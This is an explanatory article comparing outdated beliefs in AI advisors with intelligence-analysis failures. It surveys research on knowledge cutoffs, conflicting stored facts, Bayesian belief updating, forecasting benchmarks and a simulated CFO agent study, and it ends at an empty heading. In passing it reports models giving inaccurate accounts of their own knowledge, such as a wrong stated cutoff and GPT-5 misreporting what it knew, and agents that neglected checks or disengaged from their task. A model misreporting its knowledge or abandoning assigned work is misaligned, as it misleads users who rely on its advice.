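# Outdated assumptions in AI advisors, compared with failures of intelligence estimates

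## Knowledge cutoffs, priors and intelligence estimates: the background

An AI advisor is a chatbot or software agent that people consult for a judgement on policy, business, law, medicine or investment. It runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text that ends at some date. People keep consulting the advisor for months or years after that date, while governments, laws and prices change, so some of its advice rests on outdated assumptions. A user or a search engine can often supply the missing news. The model may then revise its view or treat the news as an error, a hoax or a test.

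Intelligence services have a long record of a similar failure. In several cases, analysts held a settled view of what another country would do, received reports that contradicted it, and found reasons to dismiss them. Official inquiries later reconstructed how this happened, often report by report. This detail makes the cases a useful comparison for AI advisors, since researchers have only recently begun to test how AI advisors handle outdated beliefs.

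### How a model acquires its knowledge

A language model's training consists mostly of predicting the next word or fragment of a word across trillions of words of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The model learns facts through these adjustments rather than having them entered one by one. If thousands of pages name the same person as governor of a state, the model becomes more likely to produce that name where the text calls for the governor. A model's stored knowledge is what it can say from its trained weights alone, without being shown a document. A second, shorter stage, called post-training, uses example conversations and graded answers to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

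Training does not record when each fact was last checked. Articles from 2015 and 2024 adjust the same weights. The weights normally stay fixed after release, and conversations do not change them.

Newer information therefore has to reach the model as text, usually through retrieval. Software fetches documents, often by web search, and gives them to the model before it answers. Many current models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the answer. Readers can sometimes see in the trace how the model treated a document it received.

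### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The data also cover the final months before the cutoff thinly, because people keep writing about an event for years. News reports appear in the first days, followed by commentary, court filings, encyclopaedia entries and textbook chapters. A developer who collects text today gets all of these for an event three years ago, but only the first reports of an event last month. A model's knowledge of those final months is therefore weaker than the stated cutoff suggests.

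Some developers publish two cutoff dates for a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation page for one of the company's large models, defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and lists the end of the training data separately. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. The model therefore has some knowledge of the five months in between, but its quality is doubtful. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026.

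The gap also varies by subject. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date to which a model's knowledge of a particular resource, such as Wikipedia, corresponds. Across a variety of models, the effective cutoffs of individual resources differed drastically from the reported ones. The paper traced the mismatch to the training data. New web crawls contain a lot of old material, and the filters that developers use to remove duplicates miss many near-copies, so several old versions of a page can outweigh the current one. The paper gives the example of a layperson who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, when its knowledge of the tax code stops at 2022.

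*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated models' cutoffs by finding the date after which their answers to time-sensitive factual questions got worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the declared cutoff was July 2024 and the measured one September 2023. The measured date should be treated with some caution, because the model scored lower than its rivals even on the period it knew best, and a drop from a low level is harder to date. When asked for its own cutoff, the model gave September 2021, two years before even the measured date, which would badly mislead a user who relied on it. Its refusal rate rose from 5.9% before the measured cutoff to 32.2% after it, so it still attempted about two thirds of the questions about the later period.

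Ai2, the non-profit institute that builds the open OLMo models, says that users in medicine and other fields where errors have serious consequences often treat a model's stated cutoff as a safeguard. This safeguard fails if the effective cutoff is earlier than the stated one, because the model may then present outdated facts as current.

### From cutoff to retirement

Post-training and testing take time, so every model is somewhat out of date on the day it is released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, and its *Changelog* records the model's release on 3 September, four months later. The gap was shorter for Claude Fable 5.1, which has a June 2026 cutoff and was released on 1 September. But Anthropic has promised not to retire that model before 1 September 2027, and by then its newest knowledge will be at least fourteen months old.

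Older models stay in use alongside new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached customers on 15 October 2025, according to Google Cloud, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still lists it as "active" in December 2026, about 21 months after its reliable cutoff. OpenAI will keep versions of GPT-4o running for software developers until 14 January 2027, more than three years after the cutoff of 1 October 2023 listed on its *GPT-4o* page. Google has set no end date for its Gemini 2.5 models. In September 2026 it restricted them to existing users but promised to serve them "until further notice". One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, has a cutoff of January 2025, according to Google's *Gemini models*.

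Customers have ordinary reasons to stay with an old model. A firm that has built and tested a product on one version may prefer to keep behaviour it knows rather than do the work of switching, and small models are cheap. The product's users may not know which model is answering.

### Priors and evidence

A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before considering a new piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the simplest form of Bayes' theorem, which uses odds, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

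Suppose that one bakery in twenty closes for good each year. A customer returns after a year abroad and finds her old bakery dark on a Tuesday morning. Before seeing it, she would have put the chance that it had closed at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that a bakery that has closed is dark on 95% of Tuesday mornings, while one still in business is dark on 5% of them because of illness or holidays. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19. Multiplying the prior odds by 19 gives odds of 1 to 1, so she should now put the chance that the bakery has closed for good at 50%.

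If she has been away for four years, the chance that the bakery closed in that time is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴), and seeing the same dark window raises it to about 81%. If she forgets to count the years and starts from 5% again, she will arrive at 50%, even though she has read the evidence correctly. She is using a stale prior, which was accurate when she formed it but which she has not adjusted for the time since.

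She can also misread the dark window. If she was away for one year and moves from 5% to only 15%, she is under-updating, which means moving in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. Or she may decide that the baker must be on holiday. This is explaining away, which means accepting that a report exists but attributing it to something other than change. She has in effect raised the probability that a working bakery is dark. If she puts it at 50% instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 1.9 and the posterior from 50% to 9%. This is a mistake, even though a holiday is plausible, because the original 5% already allowed for holidays.

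Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals. A dark window at three in the morning doesn't help show whether a bakery has closed down, since working bakeries are dark at that hour too. Analysts and language models don't have to calculate these probabilities to form a judgement. The terms "prior" and "diagnostic evidence" are useful because they help identify whether an error lies in the starting assumption or in the reading of the evidence.

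### Regime change

In politics, regime change means the replacement of one government or system of rule by another, often by force. Statisticians use the phrase for a lasting change in the process behind a time series, such as monthly inflation. The average may move to a new level, or two quantities that used to rise together may stop doing so. Both senses describe a lasting change in the rules that produce events. The term covers both here, along with the reversal of a long-held doctrine.

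Such changes are hard for anyone who reasons from the past. If a central bank has defended its exchange rate for ten years, forecasters have strong evidence that it will do so tomorrow, but that evidence loses most of its value on the day the bank gives up. The first signs of a break are few, and each could be an ordinary fluctuation under the old rules. A forecaster who announced a new regime after every surprise would be wrong most of the time. Some resistance to surprising reports is therefore sound practice, but it is hard to know how much evidence should overcome it.

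### Ignorance, lost time and rejection

When an advisor names an official who left office two years ago, the wrong answer can have quite different causes.

The model may not know of the change. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, give the example of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model for which they used a cutoff of September 2022. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, the governor at the cutoff, instead of Josh Shapiro. They distinguish such answers, which were once true, from confabulation, where the model gives a name that matches no recorded holder of the post. A user is unlikely to recognise an outdated answer from the way the model presents it. In six models, existing detection methods based on correctness, uncertainty and consistency did hardly better than chance at identifying facts that had changed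 after the cutoff.

A model may also lack information about how much time has passed. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) asked models directly for the current year and also had them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", where choosing "was" over "is" or "will" implies that the year is in the past. In 13 models that had not yet gone through post-training, the year at which the past tense stopped dominating fell on average within ten months of the training cutoff. When the instructions gave a different year, the year the models stated changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verbs did so in only 1.7%. A model can thus give today's date correctly and still write as though the present were its cutoff. The models tested are small by current standards, and verb tense is a narrow measure, so the result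 does not establish that advice on, say, interest rates would go wrong in the same way. But a model that does not account for the years since its cutoff is in the same position as the customer who starts again from 5%. Some developers have begun to give models the current time. In October 2026 OpenAI added periodic time reminders to its service for building agents, as an experimental option that is off by default.

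Rejection occurs when a model has the evidence but discounts it. Anthropic has evidently considered this possibility. In its standing instructions to Claude, part of which Willison (2026) reproduced, the company describes how it suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. It explains that these events fall after the training cutoff, and tells Claude to confirm them and not to deny the suspension. Rejection is not always a fault, since users type false claims and websites publish hoaxes. It is a fault when the evidence would have changed the mind of a careful reader with the same documents.

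An experimenter can separate the three causes of an outdated answer by changing what the model receives. If a reliable report is enough to correct the answer, the model lacked information about the change. If the date alone makes it more cautious about its older information, it had not accounted for the time that had passed. If it has both and still gives the old answer, it is rejecting evidence. Everyday observations seldom allow such a clean test. In January 2026, for example, some chatbots denied that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Interpreting such a denial requires knowing whether the model had access to news reports.

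### Intelligence estimates

An intelligence estimate is a formal judgement by an intelligence service about what is true or likely, written for decision-makers. A message that a tank division has moved to the border is a report, while a judgement about whether it will attack is an estimate. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council drafts National Intelligence Estimates for the president and other senior officials. The intelligence agencies negotiate the wording and may record dissents. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee prepares assessments for the prime minister and other ministers. In Israel, the research division of Military Intelligence has long led this work.

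Ministers rarely have time to read the underlying reports, so they depend on analysts to interpret them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a sanctions regime still applies depends on its answer in much the same way.

Intelligence analysts have no knowledge cutoff, because new reports reach them every day, but their views can still become outdated. This can happen when a service interprets all incoming reports through a small set of assumptions, which Israelis in 1973 came to call "the conception". A conception usually begins as a reasonable inference from good evidence. It becomes dangerous when the service uses it to decide which new reports to believe, because the service then discounts reports that should count against the conception. Many services now train their staff in structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures meant to make analysts test assumptions and alternatives.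 For instance, an analyst may compare each report with several rival hypotheses instead of only the favoured one.

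## Experiments on outdated facts stored in models

When a model names a former office-holder, it may not have stored the successor's name, or it may have stored both names but be more likely to produce the older one. The Pennsylvania answer that Elbadry and colleagues reported is easy to explain, because the new governor took office after the cutoff they used. Outdated answers about changes well before the cutoff are harder to explain. The difference matters in practice because rewording the question may be enough to retrieve a stored fact, but a missing one has to come from outside the model.

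*Set the Clock* (2024) gave early evidence that models can contain newer facts but still give outdated answers. Llama 2 had a 2022 cutoff but mostly answered time-sensitive questions with facts from around 2019. Aligning it to 2022 raised its score on that year's answers by up to 62%, even when the questions mentioned no date. But because the score covers all questions, it does not separate errors on facts the model lacked from errors on facts it had learned but did not use.

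### 8,746 changes of office-holder

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate the two. From Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, they took changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. A change qualified if it happened between 2010 and 2024, if the successor's term began within 60 days of theP predecessor's term ending, and if the predecessor had served at least 180 days, long enough to leave traces in training text. In total, 8,746 changes qualified, including Nicolas Sarkozy's handover to François Hollande in 2012. The checks were automatic, and a planned manual audit of 200 records was unfinished at publication.

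The researchers tested four open-weight base models, which anyone can download and which have not gone through post-training. They gave each model a plain question, such as "Who is the head of state of France?", and a dated one, such as "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?", with a date from the successor's term. They then computed the probability that the model gave to the predecessor's name and to the successor's, rather than asking for a written answer, and averaged it per word fragment so that long names were not at a disadvantage.

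A model has a conflict over a fact if two conditions hold:

- P(old name | plain question) > P(new name | plain question)
- P(new name | dated question) ≫ P(old name | dated question)

The first condition is that the model favours the outdated answer, and the second is that adding a date to the question brings out the newer one. The researchers counted the second condition as met whenever the newer name scored higher by any margin, but one of two names will nearly always score higher, even in a model that has learned neither. They therefore counted a record for a given model only if the newer name had an average log-probability of at least −3 per fragment, a probability of about 5%, when the question included a date. They fixed this threshold in advance, and moving it to −2.5 or −3.5 changed the rates somewhat but not the order of the models.

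| Model | Records that passed the filter | Conflicts among those | Reversed by a date prefix | Reversed by "most up-to-date" instruction | Reversed by patching at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61.4% | 41.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78.2% | 27.8% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79.4% | 15.4% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 80.5% | 19.3% | 81.6% |

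Conflicts affected a minority of the facts these models had learned. They were most common in the largest model, so they are probably not just a defect of very small models, although the four models also differ in training text and cutoff. The rates do not measure how often users get outdated answers, because the questions did not come from real conversations.

Before filtering, the older name scored higher in 53% to 54% of all records in every model, which is close to chance. Adding the date reversed only about 5% to 14% of those preferences. Many of the rest probably concern local officials and coaches whom the models never learned. The published rates also imply that the date sometimes moved the answer the wrong way. In the smallest model, it shifted 2.4% of all records from the older name to the newer one and about 1.9% in the opposite direction, so some of that model's conflicts may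 be noise. The effect was much clearer in Llama, where the corresponding figures were 7.3% and 2.8%.

### Recovering the newer name

After identifying the conflicts, Hossain and colleagues tried a shorter cue, putting a phrase such as "In 2013:" before the plain question. This reversed the preference in 61% to 81% of cases, while 93% to 98% of answers stayed the same in a comparison group without conflicts. Telling the model to give the current, most up-to-date fact reversed it in only 15% to 42%. The newer name seems to be more strongly associated in these models with particular years than with "current".

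The sample included only conflicts that had already responded to a date, so the 61% to 81% figure shows that the effect holds when the wording changes, but not that a date would correct most outdated answers. The researchers also chose the year knowing when the successor had served, which a user with an outdated belief could not do.

The effect largely disappeared when the models wrote their own answers. With the date prefix, they produced the newer name in only 1% to 15% of conflict cases, and no method got above 21%. Base models often continue a question with something other than an answer, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Scoring two names is a reasonable test of what the weights contain but a poor guide to what a user would read. The team also trained a detector to spot conflicts in advance, but it performed close to chance.

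Conflicts were most frequent for heads of state, where the rate before filtering reached 23.5% in Llama. However, the same facts rarely produced conflicts in different models. Of 1,287 records that produced a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four. A list of "commonly outdated facts" based on one model would therefore be of little use for another.

### Patching the internal states

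To see where in the model the older name wins, Hossain and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of one computation into another. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in these models. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every word fragment, called the internal state, which the next layer updates. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the dated question and save the state at its last fragment after every layer.
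2. Run the plain question, for which the model favours the older name.
3. At one layer, overwrite the state at the last fragment with the saved state from the dated run.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check which name now scores higher.
5. Repeat for each layer in turn.

The swap changed almost nothing in roughly the first 60% of the layers. Its effect then rose steeply, and swapping at the best layer reversed 72% to 85% of the answers. The best layers were near the top, at layers 22 to 27 in both Qwen models and 18 to 31 in Mistral.

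The steep rise is better evidence than the height of the peak, because it shows that the date starts to affect the choice of name at the final fragment only in the upper part of the network. The height is less informative because the state at that fragment nearly determines the next word in the last layers, so copying it there nearly copies the dated answer itself. Llama's peak was at its last layer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) also used this technique to find where a model encodes contradictory facts from its training data.

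In a further experiment, the researchers averaged the difference between dated and plain states over many conflicts and added this average to the state of a plain run, rather than using a saved state from the same question. This reversed 29% to 62% of the conflicts. A random change of the same size reversed 18% to 31%, so the direction of the change mattered, though in Mistral the gap was small (29% against 24% for the random change). The number of reversals from random changes also suggests that the models often preferred the older name by only a narrow margin.

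### The frequency hypothesis

A likely reason for the older name's advantage is that it has had more time to appear in training text. If one minister served from 2012 to 2020 and the cutoff falls in 2022, the text contains eight years of news about her and two about her successor. Training on next-word prediction therefore strengthens the older name more often. Hossain and colleagues discuss this frequency hypothesis but test it only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families rather than counting how often each name appeared. In the three larger models, conflicts peaked for changes in 2020 and 2021. The hypothesis could explain this peak, since successors from earlier years had had time to accumulate mentions and the models may not have learned the most recent ones at all, but other explanations would also fit.

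Studies of exposure support the general mechanism. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) counted facts in the training text of Ai2's OLMo and found that frequency strongly predicted whether the model could recall them. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) manipulated exposure by training existing models further on 4,000 sentences and varying how many of them tied a clue to a competing answer. More such sentences led to a stronger preference for the wrong answer in all nine runs, although the effect was about ten times as large in Ministral as in Llama. Neither study tested an older fact against the one that replaced it, as a direct test would need to.

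The order of the training text also matters. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, invented 25,000 people whose jobs and cities changed between 2000 and 2024, and trained small models on the same records either in date order or shuffled. Models trained in date order did best on the last period in their training and poorly on the others, while models trained on shuffled records did reasonably well on every period. A model can therefore favor a newer fact over an older one if the newer fact comes last in training, even if it is mentioned no more often. These models had at most 682 million weights, and their training text was far more regular than the web.

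### The year implied by a model's verbs

A model's weights might contain a consistent signal of which year is the present, even if they contain facts from many years. Van Adrichem and colleagues use verb tense to test for this signal. They define the implied current year as the first year between 1950 and 2050 for which a model is more likely to continue "In [year] there" with a present or future verb than with a past one.

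The estimates of the current year were close to the models' cutoffs but tended to be early. For eight of the 13 models, the estimate was one or two years before the cutoff year. It matched the cutoff year for four models and was a year late for one. For example, the estimate for all three Llama models was 2022, although their cutoff was December 2023.

OLMo 2's training text is public, so the researchers could compare the model's verbs with it. OLMo 2 trains first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, curated one. Counts of the same phrase in the text implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. In the larger of the two models they tested, the implied year moved from 2022 after the first stage to 2024 after the second. This is fairly direct evidence that the implied year follows the training text, though it concerns grammar rather than facts.

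The same study tested models on 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics or the most recent German chancellor. The base OLMo 2 models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts and a real but older answer for 81%, even though their verbs placed the present in 2023 or 2024. The test had no equivalent of Hossain and colleagues' filter, so it cannot show how many of the newer answers the models had stored. It does show that a model can contain good information about the date and still give outdated facts.

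Chatbots learn which year to give as the current one from the example conversations used in post-training. Before post-training, the smaller OLMo 2 model gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the question. After training on example conversations, it said 2023 every time. When the researchers moved all the years in those examples forward by 200, the resulting model said 2223. A correct answer about the year is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the model's knowledge is equally current.

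Most newer models also kept their old verb tenses when the instructions gave a different year. Qwen3.5-9B stated the new year correctly every time, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1% of cases. The 27-billion-parameter version reached 53%, the best result of any model tested. These results contrast less with the office-holder experiment than they seem to, because the date in that experiment was part of the question and picked out one fact, while here it was a general instruction about the present.

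### Invented events from the 2030s

Tests built on real changes become outdated themselves. Rishi Sunak's appointment as British prime minister in 2022 is new information for a model trained in 2021 but already in the training data of one trained in 2024, so their scores are hard to compare. Some benchmarks avoid this by inventing a change, such as moving the United Kingdom to Oceania, but the invented change contradicts much else the model has learned about the country.

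Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, wrote plausible fictional events for the years 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a World Cup. No model's training data can have included these events. The new facts also conflict with few facts that models already store. In a widely used set of altered facts, the subject and original answer appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles in 38% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the fictional events.

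The benchmark thus shows how models handle new facts when there is mostly no older answer competing with them. Three chat-trained models with 4 to 8 billion weights answered about 91% of simple questions correctly when the prompt contained the facts. On questions about an event's consequences, they answered only 33% correctly and declined to answer 44%. Some failures to use new information therefore occur without a competing older fact. For example, an advisor could accept that a government has fallen but be unable to say anything useful about the consequences.

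### From base models to advisors

Hossain and colleagues deliberately excluded chat-trained models because post-training changes how a model answers, which obscures what its weights contain. But people who want advice use chat-trained models, usually much larger and newer than the four tested. Some evidence suggests that stored and stated knowledge differ in such models too. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites earlier work in which models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one in their own words.

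*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found a gap between what OpenAI's GPT-5 said it knew and the knowledge it used, in a test meant for people who check financial forecasts against past data. When the prompt stated a date for the prediction, the share of answers in which the model claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Using knowledge from after the stated date is the reverse of giving an outdated answer, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it knows.

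Experiments that test only facts about office-holders support narrower conclusions than it may appear. One name replaces another on a known day, so a researcher can compare the probabilities a model gives to the two names. Beliefs about a central bank's policy or an army's doctrine are spread over many statements, and when the policy or doctrine changes, there may be no single new answer to compare with the old belief.

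## Experiments on how models revise beliefs when the world changes

Many questions that people put to an advisor, unlike whether an official has left office, have answers that are only more or less likely. On these questions, a new report should shift the advisor's estimate by some amount, and an experimenter can test whether the shift was too small, too large or in the wrong direction. The test needs a standard for the right shift. Researchers have used human forecasters, Bayes' theorem, market prices and artificial worlds whose rules they control, and the choice affects what the results mean.

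### News and the forecasts of a human crowd

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities for future events into a community forecast. One question was whether the US Senate would weaken or eliminate the filibuster before 2029. To find moments when news might have arrived, the researchers looked for new comments under each question, searched for articles from the week before each comment, and kept the article closest in meaning to it. The resulting test, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 question-and-news pairs.

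Each model forecast every question twice. One prompt gave the question's opening date, and the other gave the news item's date, title and headline. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the answers to probabilities. They then compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the community forecast between the same two dates.

The best of the six models changed its forecast in the same direction as the crowd (up, down or no change) in 35% of cases, about what random choice among three options would achieve. The models did better when the researchers asked only whether the news should raise, lower or not affect the forecast, with the best matching the crowd in 49% of cases. After seeing the news, all six models were further from the crowd's current forecast than they had been at the start.

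Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' shifts were much too small. Their main tables show errors and directions but not the average size of a shift, so the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the models and the crowd disagreed. Sizes are also hard to compare because the answer scale only lets a model move in steps of about ten percentage points, while the crowd can move by one point, such as from 60% to 61%.

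The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Three were DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models and three were counterparts without the same reasoning training. Even within this range, size affected the kind of error. When asked only for a direction, the two larger reasoning models tended to answer "no change", while the smallest often answered "up" when the crowd had gone down or stayed put. These results may not apply to current advisors, which are usually far larger.

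The crowd's forecast is a reasonable guide to the direction in which a model's forecast should move, but a poor measure of how far. It has a clear advantage over the eventual outcome as a standard, because a forecaster who gave an unlikely event a 10% chance was not necessarily wrong if the event happened. Metaculus also has a good record of matching its probabilities to how often events occur. But the crowd's shift reflects everything its members learned between the two dates, while the model saw only one headline, so a model that moved less than the crowd may have responded sensibly to weaker evidence. This can't be the whole explanation, since giving the models every headline in the sequence did not bring them closer to the crowd. The researchers also rescaled the community forecast with a formula that gives a crowd certain of the right answer a score of 0.73, while a model's score can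 reach 1.

### A model's own probabilities as the standard

A test can do without a crowd by checking whether a model's probabilities fit together. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with short texts on ten subjects. In one of them, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to each name with and without the evidence, and the probability that it gave to the evidence after each name. For any two options A and B, they compared two quantities:

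- Expected update = log [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]
- Observed update = log [P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence)] − log [P(A) / P(B)]

Under Bayes' theorem, a model's observed update should equal the expected update, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the two rose with model size, from 0.48 in a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 in a Qwen model with about 15 billion weights, so larger models were more consistent. But every model updated less than its own likelihoods implied. The slope of observed against expected updates was below 1 in all of them, and between 0.30 and 0.48 in the ten models for which the paper lists figures.

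With a slope of 0.48, the bakery's customer would have raised her probability from 5% to only 18% on seeing the dark window, when she should have raised it to 50%.

The method may account for some of this, since noise in the expected updates flattens the slope even when a model updates correctly. Imran and colleagues also found lower slopes where the evidence texts were less probable. They tested only base models. The measure also doesn't test accuracy, so a model with an absurd prior could still score well.

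*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied the same measure to larger, chat-trained models during games. In one game, the model had to work out which of two types of opponent it faced. The types differed in how often they chose each of two actions. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to read the LLM's belief from its internal states. In Llama 3.1 70B, the updates were about the right size in the early rounds and too small later on. By round ten, the correlation with Bayes' theorem had fallen below half its initial value.

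In this game, a given action by the opponent should shift the log-odds by the same amount in round ten as in round one, even if the question is nearly settled by then, so the shrinking updates are an error. They suggest that a model may give less weight to evidence that arrives late in a long session, even if it handles early evidence well.

### Caution relative to prediction markets

More capable models can be compared with prediction markets. Traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which 23 models received the same news sources and market prices for 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sport. In a closer analysis of a sample of 100 events, the models usually gave events that happened a lower probability than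 the market had. Llama 4 Scout rarely came close to certainty even when the market did, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely.

This looks like under-updating, but that is hard to judge from events that did happen, because for those a higher probability always looks better in hindsight. On the full set of events, GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market, and all five models that Yang and colleagues highlight were better calibrated than the market, meaning that their stated probabilities were closer to how often events occurred. Some of the models' caution may therefore have been sensible.

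The timing of the forecasts is better evidence of slow updating. Several leading models beat the market when the outcome was far off, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached and traders reacted to breaking news. But the models relied on a search tool that may have missed the latest reports, and the researchers excluded forecasts from the last three hours from their main results for a similar reason.

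### Hidden rules that change without notice

All of these tests give the model evidence about a world whose rules stay more or less the same. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) contains 256 artificial tasks in which the rules change. In one of them, the model is a production planner who must choose among four actions of increasing strength, from leaving the work sequence alone to sending an order to another line. Three of the displayed figures determine the best action, and the rest are distractions. The model can learn the rule by making up cases and seeing how well each action would do. At some point the rule changes without notice. A new figure replaces one of the three, and one of the remaining two starts to count in the opposite direction.

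The researchers tested eight models and scored their choices on a scale from 0% for random choice to 100% for the best possible choices. They also asked each model, just before the change and again at the end, which figures mattered and in which direction.

| Model | Score | Replacements identified | Reversals identified | Same assessment before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 73.6% | 27.7% | 12.1% |
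| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 57.6% | 21.5% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 49.2% | 19.6% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 31.7% | 6.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 14.7% | 2.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 21.1% | 2.4% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 6.9% | 5.9% | 33.3% |

The overall score reflects how well a model learns the rule in the first place, as well as how well it copes with change. GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9% when the rule changed and 62.5% when it stayed the same, so most of its lost points came from failing to learn the rule initially. However, it tested many more cases when the rule changed (99 on average, against 57), which may have hidden some of the change's effect. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, scored 14.7 points higher when the rule stayed the same.

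Two of the models scored near chance from the start. The other six lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch of decisions after the change, and in the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

Across all eight models, the assessment was identical before and after the change in 36.3% of eligible episodes. The rate was much lower for the two best models. Revised assessments were not always better. For example, Llama-3.1-8B revised its assessment in two thirds of episodes but identified hardly any of the actual changes.

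The same assessment can also have different causes. GPT-6 Luna re-tested fewer than one of its old cases per episode after the change, so it often had little evidence that anything had changed. GPT-6 Sol sometimes had that evidence. In one production task, a line needed stronger action when its throughput was falling, but after the change it needed stronger action when throughput was rising. GPT-6 Sol tested two cases that differed only in throughput, and the results were consistent with the new direction. It then chose the strongest action for an order on a line with sharply falling throughput, where a mild one would have been best. At the end, it correctly named the new figure but still gave the old direction for throughput.

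Every model was worse at detecting reversals than replacements. Wang and colleagues suggest that models more easily revise which factors matter than how a familiar factor works. An AI advisor might face a replacement when a central bank starts to watch wages instead of the money supply, and a reversal when a government begins to welcome the foreign investment it used to block. A model could miss the reversal even if it used all the right variables.

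When the researchers required a minimum number of test cases, the average score did not improve, and GPT-6 Sol's score fell by 7.9 points.

### A company in a downturn

An agent can't update its beliefs about a changing world if it doesn't check for new information. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, put eleven models in charge of the finances of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. Each month, the model could ask for outside funding, do nothing, or close the books, which produced accurate accounts. The run ended if the company's cash fell below zero. The economy followed disguised historical data, with expansions and recessions.

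Only 16% of runs lasted to the end. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when conditions turned from good to bad. GPT-5.4 checked the company's position only at the start and took no action in 99% of months. Its reasoning relied on increasingly old data until it stopped engaging with the task. Qwen3.5-397B kept requesting forecasts but never closed the books. It had formed an optimistic plan in the first month, the forecasts reinforced it, and it put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone.

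The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 9 billion weights and survived in 80% of runs, while its much larger relative survived in 20%, so size did not protect models from failure. Two finance professionals also played, and both survived. They closed the books in 94% of months and built up a large cash reserve before the downturn. They may have had an advantage, because the paper gives the same years of experience for them as for the two experts who checked the simulator, which suggests they could be the same people.

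Han and colleagues' simulation required agents to decide when to check whether the world had changed, and most checked too rarely or ignored the company's own accounts. Tests that supply the evidence miss this weakness. However, the simulation does not isolate the effect of failing to update, because a company that raises no money may fail in any economy.

The optimistic plan is a prior about what works rather than about a fact. Advisors have many such priors, including views on whether firms should compete on price or on quality. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) found that models gave much the same strategy advice whatever the context. A model that recommends the same strategy to firms in very different positions will probably keep recommending it to one firm after that firm's position has changed. The advice is not necessarily outdated, since some advice may hold for most firms. But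 a prior about what works may be harder to correct than a belief about who is governor, because no single report contradicts it.

### Over-reaction to laboratory data

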